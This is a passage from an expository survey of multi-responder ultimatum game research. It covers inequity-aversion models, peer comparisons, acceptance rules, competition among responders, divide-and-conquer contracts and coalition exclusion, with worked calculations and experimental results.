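Fehr and Schmidt say that whom responders compare themselves with, and how much each comparison matters, is ultimately an empirical question, and that social context and closeness probably affect the answer. They gave all the other players equal weight because people enter the laboratory as equals and receive their roles at random. That is a reasonable starting point, but it excludes the possibility that a responder cares most about the other responder.

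Comparisons can even make responders easier to exploit. In the competition game, the proposer makes one offer and only one accepting responder collects it. If someone else is going to accept a very low offer, refusing cannot restore equality and only ensures that the refuser is among those who get nothing. Fehr and Schmidt proved that if the proposer's own *b* is below (*n* − 1)/*n*, there is therefore an equilibrium in which the proposer offers nothing and every responder accepts, however much the responders dislike inequality. Equilibria with positive offers also exist, but only if every responder would refuse anything less, so the least demanding responder limits how high the offer can be.

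A French experiment by Güth, Nadège Marchand and Jean-Louis Rullière came close to the harsh outcome. By the fifth and final round, 71% of responders had set a threshold of zero, and the average offer was 15% of the pie. Inequity aversion is compatible with such low offers, but selfish responders would accept them too, so the experiment gives no evidence for inequity aversion.

### Caring about the worst-off player

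Someone can care about the other responder without wanting equality. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, proposed that people want to raise everybody's earnings, especially those of whoever has least. In the three-player form that Riedl and Výrašteková used, the utility is

*U*ᵢ = *gx*ᵢ + (1 − *g*)[*h* × (smallest share) + (1 − *h*) × (total)],

where *g* and *h* lie between 0 and 1. The total counts in full, whoever receives it.

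Let both weights be 0.5. With a pie of 12, A's utility is 5.25 from the split (6,3,3) and only 4.5 from (9,3,0), because B gets nothing in the second. Rejecting either split brings zero, so A accepts both, and would accept any other split that gives A a positive amount. Under unanimity, a responder with Charness and Rabin's preferences therefore votes exactly like a selfish one, though for a different reason. Such preferences would also fit the lack of rejections in the dummy game.

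Charness and Rabin recognise that these preferences cannot explain why people reject low offers. They add reciprocity, which they set out most simply for two players:

*U* = *w* × (the other's money) + (1 − *w*) × (own money).

The weight *w* can differ depending on whether a player is ahead or behind, and it drops if the other player has misbehaved. A responder who is offered 2 units of 12, with 10 for the proposer, gets a utility of 2 + 8*w* from accepting, and rejects if the proposer's greed has lowered *w* below −0.25. Inequity aversion is a special case of this formula in which *w* is negative for anyone who is behind, even if the other player has done nothing wrong.

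To separate the two, Charness and Rabin ran 29 small games with 467 participants. Few people paid to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's earnings, and only a minority did so even when it was free. About half gave up money in ways that increased inequality, as long as the amount was small and total earnings rose. In the three-player games, people also cared how money was divided among the others, a concern that Fehr and Schmidt excluded from their model for simplicity.

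Charness and Rabin's main complaint about the ultimatum game is that rejecting an offer reduces inequality only when the proposer has just given the responder a reason for revenge. Adding another responder helps a little, because an experimenter can hold one responder's offer fixed and vary the other's, but it doesn't remove the problem. If a proposer offers A 3 units and B 6, A may resent B's better position or may be angry that the proposer chose to favour B.

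### Two separate deals

One way to loosen the link between the responders is to use parallel games, with a separate pie for each responder. A better offer to B then does not reduce what the proposer can offer A.

Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts, surprisingly, that a generous offer to *j* should still not make *i* more demanding in this design, because refusing only widens the gap between them. Suppose that each pie has size 1, that the proposer keeps the remainder of both, and that *j* accepts. If *i* gets no more than *j* and accepts, the gaps to the proposer and *j* add up to 2 − 3*x*ᵢ. If *i* refuses, they add up to 1, because *j* still has *x*ⱼ and the proposer still has 1 − *x*ⱼ. Accepting is better when *x*ᵢ > *a*/(2 + 3*a*). This threshold doesn't depend on *x*ⱼ and is the same as under unanimity. The formula for a responder who gets more than *j* is also unchanged.

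Knez and Camerer (1995), in *Outside Options and Social Comparison in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, found that half of the responders demanded more when they knew that the other responder was getting a higher offer. In their parallel games, each pie was 10 dollars, and a responder who refused received a fixed payment, or outside option, of 2 dollars in one position and 4 dollars in the other.

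Otto and Dittmer (2018), in *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game*, describe the result somewhat differently. Half of the responders adjusted their demands to the other offer, some upwards and some downwards. Otto and Dittmer suggest that those who adjusted upwards compared themselves with the other responder, while those who adjusted downwards compared themselves with the proposer, who has less left after making a generous offer to someone else. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives a downward adjustment for a responder who is ahead of the other responder.

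It is difficult to conclude more because the responders have different outside options. If both get 5 dollars, the offers are equal, but one responder gains 3 dollars over their outside option and the other gains only 1. Offers of 4 and 6 dollars give each a gain of 2. A responder in the weaker position who sees the other get 6 may regard this as favouritism or as proper compensation for a better alternative. Knez and Camerer concluded that players interpreted the amount to be divided in self-serving ways, which kept them disagreeing.

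This probably explains much of the rejection rate, which stayed around 50% over five trials, about three times the usual level. Refusing also cost little, since a responder with a 4-dollar alternative lost only 50 cents by turning down 4.50 dollars. A mild grievance was enough to prompt a refusal, so the high rejection rate is weak evidence of envy. The link between one responder's demands and the other's offer is better evidence, because each responder's outside option stayed the same while the offer to the other responder varied.

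A later experiment removed the unequal alternatives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Counterfactual Comparison on Fairness in Gain-Loss Contexts*, showed 58 students in Beijing two divisions of 10 yuan, one for themselves and one for another responder. Students rejected unequal offers more often, and rated them as less fair, when the other responder's offer was better. But the proposers and the other responder were fictitious, and to keep the students attentive, every trial required them to indicate which of the two offers was larger or smaller. This must have made the comparison hard to ignore. The study shows that people can react to another responder's offer, but the effect may be weaker when they aren't prompted to compare.

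### How strong is the comparison?

Ho and Su (2009), in *Peer-Induced Fairness in Games*, tried to measure on the same scale how strongly responders compare themselves with the proposer and with the other responder. In their experiment, a proposer played with one responder and then, with a new pie of the same size, with another. Before the second game, the second responder saw the amount of the first offer plus a random error. The first responder knew nothing about the second offer, so only the second responder could compare the two.

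Roelse (2012), in *Forward Looking Fairness in Games*, sets out the model step by step. The second responder estimates the first offer from the signal, along with the chance that the first responder accepted it. If acceptance was certain and the estimate is *e*, the value of accepting an offer *y* from a pie of 1 is

*y* − *d* × max(1 − 2*y*, 0) − *r* × max(*e* − *y*, 0).

Here *d* is the weight on getting less than the proposer, and *r* is the weight on getting less than the first responder. Refusing is worth zero. For a responder who gets less than both, the threshold is (*d* + *re*)/(1 + 2*d* + *r*), which rises with the first offer, *e*.

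Ho and Su estimated that the comparison between responders was twice as strong as the comparison with the proposer. For example, if *d* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, the threshold would be 25% without a first responder to compare with, 30% if the first responder got 40% of the pie, and 33% if the first responder got half.

The ratio compares the weights on each unit of difference, but the differences are usually unequal in size. If the second responder gets 40% of the pie and the first got 45%, the second is 20 points behind the proposer but only 5 behind the first responder. Even with double the weight, the comparison with the first responder causes half as much dissatisfaction as the comparison with the proposer. Ho and Su's result is therefore consistent with the proposer's share being the larger grievance in most games. They also estimated that only 50% of their subjects were fairness-minded.

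The estimate also may not apply to other groups. Roelse repeated the experiment with 75 pupils at a Dutch high school and found no support for the effect. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect, and the pupils may differ from Ho and Su's subjects, so the result lowers confidence in the estimate but doesn't refute it.

### A gap in earnings or a standard for offers

In Ho and Su's formula, unlike Fehr and Schmidt's, the second responder's discomfort at being behind the first disappears when the second refuses. A dislike of consenting to worse treatment than someone else received would explain this better than a dislike of having less money, because after the refusal the first responder keeps the money and the second has nothing. On this reading, the first responder's offer serves as a standard for what the proposer owes the second.

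Bohnet and Zeckhauser tried to distinguish between these two ideas. They argued that if responders care about their standing relative to other responders, learning about other offers should not lead to more rejections, because rejecting a positive offer costs the responder money and puts them further behind. The exception is a responder who expects everyone else to reject as well. If responders instead believe that equals deserve equal treatment, they may reject an offer lower than those made to others, even though doing so widens the gap.

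Their 228 subjects played five rounds with changing partners. Each proposer had only one responder, so no proposer could favour one responder over another. In some sessions, responders learned the average offer of all proposers before deciding. Proposers always knew the size of the pie. In some sessions responders also knew that it was 30 dollars, while in others they knew only that it was equally likely to be 10 or 30.

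| What responders knew | Average offer | First round | Last round | Offers of exactly half | Most profitable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $8.12 | $7.71 | $8.42 | 23% | $5 |
| Size of the pie | $10.75 | $11.64 | $10.14 | 25% | $10 |
| Average offer | $10.24 | $8.82 | $11.39 | 24% | $10 |
| Both | $12.46 | $11.74 | $12.52 | 43% | $15 |

The cleanest comparison is between sessions where responders knew the size of the pie, because otherwise the average offer also gave them a clue to its size. Telling these responders the average offer raised the mean offer by about $1.70 and made equal splits much more common. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's estimates also imply that responders became roughly 12 percentage points more likely to reject an offer of a given size.

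In the first round, proposers offered almost the same amount whether or not responders would see the average. Offers then fell when responders could not see it and rose slightly when they could. Proposers seem to have learned that responders who saw the average were harder to please, and half the pie became the most profitable of the three common offers. Their greater generosity therefore does not prove that they came to care more about equality among responders.

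A simple concern with relative earnings predicts fewer rejections, but rejections increased, so Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that responders were applying a norm of equal treatment. The experiment supports that conclusion for comparisons with a group average. It is less informative about favouritism, because responders who see an average learn what is customary, not whether their own proposer chose to treat somebody else better. Bohnet and Zeckhauser also note that earlier experiments, in which people learned of just one other offer, had found only modest effects.

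Experiments with two proposers and one responder also support the idea of a standard. They suggest that an offer can look worse beside a better one even when there is no other responder to envy. Otto and Dittmer had 84 students play such games, in which the responder could accept both offers and keep both sums. Responders rejected an offer more often when the other was higher. In the repeated games, they may have been trying to push up future offers. But Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second experiment with 67 students, who saw offers from two supposed proposers and could respond only to the one a computer selected.

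If responders judge their own offers against other offers, hiding the other offers may not stop the comparison. *Transparency and Fairness in Organizational Decisions*, a study built on a paired ultimatum game, proposes that the mere existence of a peer can inflate people's sense of what they deserve, even when the peer's allocation is secret. Responders who know there is another responder but not what that person was offered would then already be comparing their own offer with an imagined amount. Experiments that use such responders as the control group, as Knez and Camerer's did, would underestimate how much the presence of another responder matters.

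## Third view: fairness depends on whose consent the proposer needs

The first two views explain offers by what responders will accept. The third view starts with the proposer, who wants to spend as little as possible to get the votes needed. This proposer considers only how much it takes to prevent a refusal, not why a responder would refuse. Equality among responders is then a by-product of the acceptance rule, because the proposer gives money only to responders whose votes are needed and nothing to the rest.

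Like the earlier views, this one assumes that responders may reject low offers. If every responder were selfish, the rule about whose consent the proposer needs would hardly change the split. The rule matters much more when responders require larger offers before they accept. The calculations below therefore give the responders acceptance thresholds, without specifying whether these come from pride, envy or anger.

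### The price of one vote and the price of two

Suppose the pie is 1 and two responders, A and B, have independent thresholds, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/3. An offer of *x*, up to 1/3, then wins a responder's vote with probability 3*x*. The proposer offers *x* to A and *y* to B, choosing both to maximize expected earnings.

Take the single-acceptance rule first, in the form that Takesue and colleagues use, where both responders collect their shares if either accepts. The proposal fails only if both refuse, which has probability (1 − 3*x*)(1 − 3*y*). It therefore passes with probability 3*x* + 3*y* − 9*xy*, and the proposer expects to earn

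(3*x* + 3*y* − 9*xy*)(1 − *x* − *y*).

If the proposer gives away a fixed total *t* = *x* + *y*, with *t* no larger than 1/3, only the term −9*xy* depends on how A and B share it. This term is zero when one of them gets everything and negative otherwise, so the proposer should give all of *t* to one responder, say A. Expected earnings are then 3*t*(1 − *t*), which rise with *t* until *t* = 1/2. The proposer therefore raises the offer to 1/3, where A is certain to accept. Giving more would not raise the chance of acceptance, so the best split is (2/3, 1/3, 0), and the proposer earns 2/3.

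Under unanimity the proposal passes only if both accept, which has probability 3*x* × 3*y*. Expected earnings are

9*xy*(1 − *x* − *y*).

For a given total *t*, the product *xy* is largest when both responders get *t*/2. Substituting this gives (9/4)*t*²(1 − *t*), which peaks at *t* = 2/3. The best split is therefore (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which both responders are certain to accept.

| Split (proposer, A, B) | Chance of passing, single acceptance | Proposer's expected earnings | Chance of passing, unanimity | Proposer's expected earnings |
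|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 100% | 0.67 | 0% | 0 |
| (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | 75% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.17 |
| (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 100% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 94% | 0.47 | 56% | 0.28 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 100% | 0.33 | 100% | 0.33 |

The same selfish proposer favours one responder under single acceptance but practises perfect group fairness under unanimity. Under single acceptance, even the best pair of equal offers, about 19% each, would earn the proposer only 0.51. The proposer neglects B only because A's vote is enough to secure the deal. Takesue and colleagues call the neglected responder strategically irrelevant. Under partial agreement, the proposer earns nothing unless both responders accept, so the calculation is the same as under unanimity.

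### How far the result depends on the thresholds

Under unanimity, the proposer and the responders get exactly equal shares partly because of the particular numbers chosen. If thresholds run only up to 1/4, the best split is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The responders still get equal shares, but the proposer gets twice as much as either.

The proposer's best offer also depends on whether the responders' thresholds are independent. Suppose A and B come from the same community and always have the same threshold, which the proposer does not know. Under unanimity, equal offers of *x* pass with probability 3*x*, rather than 9*x*² as with independent thresholds, because a proposal that satisfies one responder satisfies both. The proposer maximises 3*x*(1 − 2*x*), offers each responder 1/4 and keeps 1/2, with a 25% risk of rejection. When the thresholds are independent, satisfying one responder does not guarantee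 satisfying the other, so the proposer offers more to reduce the risk of rejection.

Single acceptance does not always lead to favouritism either. Suppose half of responders accept anything above zero and the other half insist on half the pie. Offering one cent to each of two responders succeeds with probability 3/4 and earns the proposer almost 0.75 on average, while offering one responder half the pie always succeeds but earns only 0.5. The proposer therefore does better by treating A and B alike, though both are offered almost nothing. Spreading the money is better when small offers have a good chance of success and raising that chance further is expensive, whereas concentrating it is better when, as in the main example, each extra unit offered to the same responder removes a growing fraction of the remaining risk.

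All of these cases assume that the proposer cannot tell the responders apart. Suppose the proposer knows that A will accept 10% and that B insists on 30%. Under unanimity, the proposer offers each of them their minimum, and the split is (60%, 10%, 30%). Under single acceptance, the proposer needs only A to accept, so the split is (90%, 10%, 0). A reputation for toughness therefore helps a responder under unanimity but hurts them under single acceptance.

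The same reasoning applies to larger groups. If three of five responders must accept and each is known to want 10%, the proposer gives 10% to three of them, keeps 70% and leaves the other two with nothing. If only uniform offers were allowed, the proposer would have to give all five 10% and would keep only 50%. Banning targeted offers can therefore protect responders whose consent the proposer does not need.

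Unanimity is a less reliable guide to the outcome when bargaining continues after a refusal. Halko and Seppälä cite a 1996 result by Vijay Krishna and Roberto Serrano on a three-player game of offers and counteroffers. The game has many subgame perfect equilibria if only unanimous agreements count, but only one if satisfied players can leave with their shares. A single-round game avoids this difficulty because nobody can hold out for a better proposal.

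### A favoured responder who dislikes being ahead

The argument so far assumes that A does not care how B is treated. But a favoured responder might refuse a deal that leaves B with nothing, and the proposer would then have to pay B after all. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion gives a way to quantify this objection.

Suppose both responders have the weights used earlier, *a* = 1 for being behind and *b* = 0.5 for being ahead, and the proposer knows this. Under single acceptance, B gets nothing and votes against the proposal, so A's vote decides. If A also refuses, everyone gets nothing, so the earlier thresholds apply. A demands 2/7 of the pie (about 28.6%) when B gets nothing, and each responder demands 20% when the offers are equal.

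The proposer therefore keeps 3/5 of the pie by treating the responders equally and 5/7 by winning only A's vote, so favouritism is still more profitable.

Because A dislikes inequality, the proposer must pay more for A's vote than if B also got 20%. But the extra money goes to A, as compensation for the unequal split, and B still gets nothing.

A compromise does not help the proposer. Each unit given to B reduces the amount A must receive to vote yes by 3/7 of a unit, so the proposer is still 4/7 of a unit worse off. With other weights, the reduction is (*a* + *b*)/(2 + 2*a* − *b*). This offsets the unit given to B only if *b* is at least 1 + *a*/2, and Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is below 1. In their model, then, a proposer who needs only A's vote keeps more by giving B nothing, however averse to inequality A is.

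A responder with a strict principle would be a greater obstacle for the proposer. Suppose A refuses any proposal that gives B less than a tenth of the pie, however much A receives. The proposer must then give B at least a tenth or lose A's vote. Responders in Fehr and Schmidt's model will always trade B's loss against their own gain, but people who follow a rule like A's may not.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that egalitarian groups form because weaker members band together to punish anyone who tries to dominate them. Takesue and colleagues point out that favouritism threatens such a coalition, because a favoured member has little reason to join in the punishment. The calculation above supports them. If A has mild egalitarian feelings, the proposer must offer A more to break the coalition, but can still break it. The objection is weaker if A may later be the one left out, since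 A then has a selfish reason to defend B.

### Competing for a single share

Halko and Seppälä observe that responders lose their veto power in the competition game, where only one accepting responder can collect. If only one responder refuses, that responder gets nothing and the proposer deals with the other.

Under single acceptance, a responder who refuses in protest still collects if the other accepts, so refusing loses the responder money only if it stops the proposal. A responder who refuses under competition gives up the chance of a share even if the proposal goes through.

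The table compares the rules when each responder is offered 20% of the pie and believes that the other will accept with probability 0.8. All amounts are percentages of the pie, averaged over what the other responder might do.

| Rule | Proposer's share if the proposal passes | What refusing costs the responder | What it costs the proposer | Proposer's loss per unit the responder gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
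| One responder | 80 | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| Unanimity | 60 | 16 | 48 | 3 |
| Single acceptance | 60 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Competition | 80 | 12 | 16 | 1.3 |

In the competition game, accepting is worth 12 on average because the two responders draw lots for the 20 if both accept. Refusing stops the deal only if the other responder also refuses, which happens one time in five, so the proposer loses 16 on average. A responder who wants to hurt a greedy proposer therefore gets about a third as much punishment for each unit given up as in the two-player game. This ratio falls further as others accept more often, so each responder's willingness to accept discourages the others from refusing.

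Competition would lower offers even if it had no effect on anyone's threshold. Keep the thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, and let *n* responders compete for an offer of *y*. The offer fails only if all of them refuse, so the proposer expects to earn

(1 − *y*)[1 − (1 − 3*y*)ⁿ].

The proposer's best offer is 33% of the pie with one responder, about 26% with two and about 16% with five. With more responders, the proposer is more likely to find one who will accept a low offer. Lower offers under competition therefore do not by themselves show that responders have become more submissive.

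Offers are even lower in the equilibrium among selfish players. Krakovská and colleagues find that the proposer offers zero if at least one responder would accept it, and otherwise offers the smallest positive unit. These outcomes are the same for many responders as for one, because a single selfish responder already has no bargaining power.

The rules of the competitive game also make group fairness impossible, because only one responder can be paid. If the accepted offer is half the pie, the proposer and the successful responder get equal shares and the other responder gets nothing, even if both responders had the same chance of being chosen.

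### A fair share derived from a market

Krakovská and colleagues extended this game to several proposers and used it to estimate what people might regard as a fair share. Each proposer has a pie of size 1 and announces an offer. The responders see all the offers, and each chooses one proposer without knowing the others' choices. If several choose the same proposer, one of them, picked at random, gets the share. A proposer whom nobody chooses earns nothing.

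The highest offer attracts a crowd, so a lower one can be the better choice. With two proposers and two responders, both responders go for the higher offer if it is more than twice the lower one. Otherwise, writing *s*₁ for the lower offer and *s*₂ for the higher, each picks the lower with probability

(2*s*₁ − *s*₂)/(*s*₁ + *s*₂).

Krakovská and colleagues show that this strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning a rare responder who behaved differently could not spread through a population that used it. If both proposers expect it, each offers half of their pie. Each proposer has a 3/4 chance of attracting at least one responder, so proposers and responders all earn 3/8 of a pie on average. A quarter of the total is lost on average because the responders sometimes choose the same proposer and leave the other pie undivided.

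For *K* proposers and *L* responders, with at least two of each, the equilibrium offer is

*s* = *L*(*K* − 1)ᴸ / [*K*ᴸ⁺¹ − (*K* − 1)ᴸ⁻¹((*K* − 1)*K* + *L*)].

With two proposers and two responders, the predicted offer is 50%. Adding a third responder lowers it to 27%, while adding a third proposer raises it to 73%. In computer simulations with populations of 420 proposers and 420 responders, offers settled close to the predictions.

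The figure of 36.8% comes from a very large market with as many proposers as responders. The equilibrium offer there is 1/(*e* − 1), or 58.2%, and a proposer attracts at least one responder with probability 1 − 1/*e*, or 63.2%. Since the two sides are equal in number, a responder earns 0.632 × 0.582 = 0.368 on average, and a proposer earns 0.632 × 0.418 = 0.264.

The figure of 31.8% follows from this gap. If proposers earn less than responders, some people should give up the role of proposer, which makes the remaining proposers better off. The two roles pay the same when there are about 87 proposers for every 100 responders. Proposers then offer 53.4%, and everyone earns 31.8% of a pie on average.

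Krakovská and colleagues suggest that a responder who later meets a single proposer may think it fair to receive what the larger market would have provided. They point to similar figures in experiments. In a study by Solnick, for example, the smallest offer responders would accept in the two-player game averaged 30.8%. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, a meta-analysis by Cochard and colleagues found a mean gift of 30.6%.

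The resemblance is weak evidence for the theory, because the ratio of proposers to responders can produce almost any threshold. In a large market, a responder earns 13.5% of a pie when there are half as many proposers as responders, and 60.7% when there are twice as many. Equal numbers and equal earnings are natural cases to consider, but there is no evidence that people have either ratio in mind. It is also unclear why they would remember average earnings, which include the times they got nothing. Successful responders receive 58.2% in the market with equal numbers and 53.4% in the one with equal earnings, so someone who took the usual offer as a standard would demand more than half.

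The model's result also depends heavily on responders being unable to coordinate. If they could each agree to choose a different proposer, every proposer would be sure of a partner and could offer nothing. Krakovská and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are heavily simplified. For a game with one proposer, the more useful lesson from their model is that responders can earn a substantial share without any preference for fairness if proposers have to compete for them.

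### Unequal offers when both must agree

Unanimity led to equal offers in the first calculation because one responder's decision did not affect what the other could gain by refusing. In many real negotiations, what one party gains by refusing depends on what the others decide. For example, a shop owner who refuses to join a new shopping centre may do well if the other shops also stay out, and badly if they all move in.

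Suppose a proposer needs the signatures of two responders, A and B. A responder who refuses earns 10 if the other also refuses, but only 2 if the other signs. A responder who signs receives the amount offered, whatever the other does. The offers described here leave a responder indifferent between signing and refusing, so the proposer would add a cent to each.

If the proposer offers 2 to each responder, both may sign, since neither can do better by refusing alone. But both may also refuse, because a responder who expects the other to refuse would give up 10 to get 2 by signing. Any equal offer below 10 carries this risk. The proposer must therefore pay 10 to each, or 20 in total, to be certain that both will sign when the offers are equal.

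With unequal offers, the proposer can get the same certainty for a total of 12. The proposer offers 10 to A, who can then sign regardless of what B does. B sees A's offer and understands that A will sign. Refusing is then worth only 2 to B, so an offer of 2 is enough. Because A and B are identical, the proposer could also have reversed the offers.

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, analysed contracts of this kind, in which one partner's decision affects the others. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, restates the result with two partners who each lose 2 by joining alone and 1 by joining together. The cheapest offers that guarantee both will sign are 2 to one partner and 1 to the other. Favouritism saves money here only because joining becomes more attractive when others join. If refusing were worth 2 when the other partner refuses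 and 10 when the other signs, the proposer would have to pay each partner 10, and treating them differently would save nothing.

When the partners differ, the proposer must also decide whom to favour. In one of Halac's examples, two investors hold 10 and 20 units of capital, a safe investment returns 10%, and a project's chance of success is the amount invested divided by 30. The investor who receives the more generous contract must be willing to invest alone. If the firm favours the larger investor, whose money alone gives the project a two-thirds chance, a return of 15% on success is enough. The smaller investor then accepts 10%, and the firm pays 4 units in total. Favouring the smaller investor would require a return of 30% and cost 5 units, so the firm offers the better terms to the investor who already has more.

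Employers can face the same problem when they pay for effort. Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, showed that the cheapest bonuses may differ even between identical workers who all do the same thing. Suppose three workers each handle one task, and the project succeeds only if all three tasks do. Effort costs a worker 1 and guarantees that the worker's task succeeds. Without effort, the task succeeds with probability 1/2. The employer sees only whether the project succeeds.

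If the other two workers are idle, one worker's effort raises the chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4, and it takes a bonus of 8 to make that effort worthwhile. If one other worker is working, effort raises the chance from 1/4 to 1/2, and a bonus of 4 is enough. If both others are working, effort raises the chance from 1/2 to 1, and a bonus of 2 is enough. Bonuses of 8, 4 and 2 therefore guarantee everyone's effort for a total of 14, whereas equal bonuses would have to be 8 each, or 24 in total.

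Among identical workers, it does not matter who gets the 8. But *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2024), a set of lecture slides on the same model, shows that a tiny difference in the cost of effort can decide who does. If the workers' costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the best bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. An outsider would see one worker earning four times as much as another, with no difference in performance to justify it.

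How much the proposer saves by unequal treatment depends on how far the responders trust one another to refuse. In the example with 10 and 2, suppose each responder believes that the other will sign with probability *q*. Refusing is worth 10 − 8*q* to each of them, so equal offers cost the proposer 20 − 16*q* in total. The unequal offers cost 12, so equal offers are cheaper when *q* is above 1/2, equally expensive at 1/2 and more expensive below it.

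If the responders can decide jointly, equal offers of 2 are not enough, because the two can refuse together and earn 10 each. Offers of 10 and 2 still work, because with an extra cent on top of the 10, A does better by signing than by joining B in a refusal. Winter's workers, by contrast, all gain if everyone makes an effort, so equal bonuses of 2 are enough if they can coordinate.

*Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) proves a more general version of the comparison with *q*. In a large class of such games, offers that win partners over one at a time are the cheapest unless the proposer can count on a fairly favourable outcome whenever several outcomes are possible. In the example, the threshold is *q* = 1/2.

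Other changes to the setting remove the advantage of unequal offers. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, lets the employer choose both the workers' bonuses and how their efforts combine. In the cheapest arrangement, each worker adds the same amount to the chance of success and gets the same bonus. In the example with three workers, each would add a third and receive 3, so the bonuses would total 9 instead of 14.

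Secrecy matters too. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if the offers are private and a partner who receives a surprising offer keeps the same beliefs about the others' offers. The example suggests why. If A expects B to sign anyway, the proposer can secretly cut A's offer from 10 to 2 and A will still accept, so nobody would expect the proposer to offer A 10.

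An ordinary ultimatum game lacks this structure because a responder who refuses earns nothing, regardless of what the other responder does. But the structure can arise in parallel games if responders dislike inequality. Let A and B have the weights *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, face separate pies of size 1, see both offers and vote simultaneously. If both refuse, everyone gets nothing, so nobody is behind. If only A refuses, A falls behind both the proposer and B, which lowers A's utility to −0.5.

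B's acceptance therefore makes refusing less attractive to A. A demands 2/7 of the pie if B refuses, but only 1/5 if B accepts an offer of at least 1/5. To be sure of both votes, the proposer can offer 2/7 to one responder and 1/5 to the other, about 0.49 of the pie in total. Equal offers would have to be 2/7 each, or about 0.57 in total. The proposer can keep more by treating two identical responders unequally, even when both dislike inequality.

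## Fourth view: people share fairly inside a pair and leave others out

In the single-acceptance example above, a purely strategic proposer kept two thirds of the pie and gave A the rest, which is (8,4,0) for a pie of 12. A proposer who believed in fair shares but felt no obligation to B would have split the pie equally with A, giving (6,6,0). B gets nothing in either case, but A's share distinguishes the two motives.

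Two business partners, for example, may insist on dividing their profits equally without thinking that they owe anything to a friend they never invited to join. They can hold this norm sincerely and still leave people out, because it covers how partners should treat each other but not whom to choose as a partner. It even gives them a reason to keep the group small, since an equal share is larger when fewer people divide the money.

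In *Evolution of Fairness and Group Formation in Multi-Player Ultimatum Games*, Nishimura, Okada and Shirata (2015) distinguish in-group fairness from the in-group favouritism that psychologists study. Favouritism concerns existing groups, such as people with the same tastes or background, whereas in-group fairness can arise among people with nothing in common, because the proposer creates the group by choosing a partner.

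### Choosing a partner first

*Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game* (Okada and Riedl, 2005) studied a three-person game in which the proposer chooses partners before proposing a division. All three players can divide a sum of 1, while any two can divide a smaller sum, *v*. If the proposer picks both responders, both must agree to the division. If the proposer picks only one, that responder alone votes, and the excluded player gets nothing. In either case, a refusal leaves everyone with nothing.

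Choosing a pair wastes 1 − *v* of the pie. A selfish proposer who expects selfish responders therefore includes everybody, since both votes cost almost nothing. A proposer who always shares equally earns more in a pair whenever *v* is above 2/3, because an equal share is *v*/2 in a pair and 1/3 in the full group. For example, if the full group divides 12 units and a pair divides 10, the proposer gets 4 in the full group and 5 in a pair. When the proposer chooses the pair, the proposer and the partner gain 1 unit each, and the excluded player loses 4.

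### What proposers and partners did

Okada and Riedl found that a large majority of proposers chose a pair when *v* was relatively high. In their working paper of the same title (1999), pairs had between 6.7% and 30% less to divide than the full group. Proposers excluded between one sixth and almost one third of all participants. A pair leaves out one player in three, so between half and nearly all of the proposers must have chosen one. The proposers' choices wasted between 5% and 20% of the available money. In a companion paper, *When Culture does not matter*, Okada and Riedl found no significant difference between players in Austria and Japan.

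Nishimura and colleagues give more detailed figures for sessions of this game in Amsterdam in March 2003. The full group had 3000 points to divide, and pairs had 2800, 2500, 2100 or 1200. Participants played eight rounds with changing partners and the same value of *v* throughout. The table gives the average offer for whichever group size was more common. The offers are converted to points on the assumption that the researchers measured every offer as a fraction of 3000, as their comparison with a theoretical model implies.

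| Pair's sum | *v* | Proposers who chose a pair | Average offer | Offer as a share of the sum divided | What the proposer kept if all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2800 | 0.93 | 82.5% | 927 to one partner | 33% | 1873 |
| 2500 | 0.83 | 90% | 981 to one partner | 39% | 1519 |
| 2100 | 0.70 | 32.5% | 690 to each responder | 23% | 1620 |
| 1200 | 0.40 | 3% | 750 to each responder | 25% | 1500 |

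The first three percentages for choosing a pair come from the opening round, and they did not fall in later rounds. Proposers were willing to exclude someone, but only when they gave up few points by doing so. When a pair had only 1200 points to share, almost all proposers chose the full group.

Pairs did not split the money evenly on average. Partners received about 39% when *v* was 0.83, which is close to the usual offer in two-player games, and only about a third when *v* was 0.93. In points, both average offers were slightly below 1000, the amount each player would have received from an equal three-way split, so the typical partner got roughly a group-fair share and the proposer kept the rest. This division is closer to (8,4,0) than to (6,6,0), although a minority of proposers could have shared equally with their partners.

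Riedl and Výrašteková note that partners tolerated the exclusion of others, but partners still protected their own shares. In the two conditions where pairs were common, an offer was certain to be accepted only above about 1125 or 1140 points, compared with about 1000 points per responder in the full group.

### How responders' demands make exclusion profitable

These demands could explain most of the exclusion by themselves. Suppose a selfish proposer makes only safe offers. In the full group, two acceptances cost 1000 points each and leave the proposer 1000. In a pair, one acceptance costs about 1130. That leaves 1670 when the pair has 2800 points, 1370 when it has 2500, 970 when it has 2100 and only 70 when it has 1200. The proposer should choose the pair in the first two cases, be almost indifferent in the third and avoid it in the last, which is close to what happened in Amsterdam. (Partners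 in the poorer pairs would probably have settled for less than 1130, so the last two figures are rough.)

Okada and Riedl explain their results in a similar way. Responders punish low offers, and selfish proposers anticipate this, which leads them to exclude some responders.

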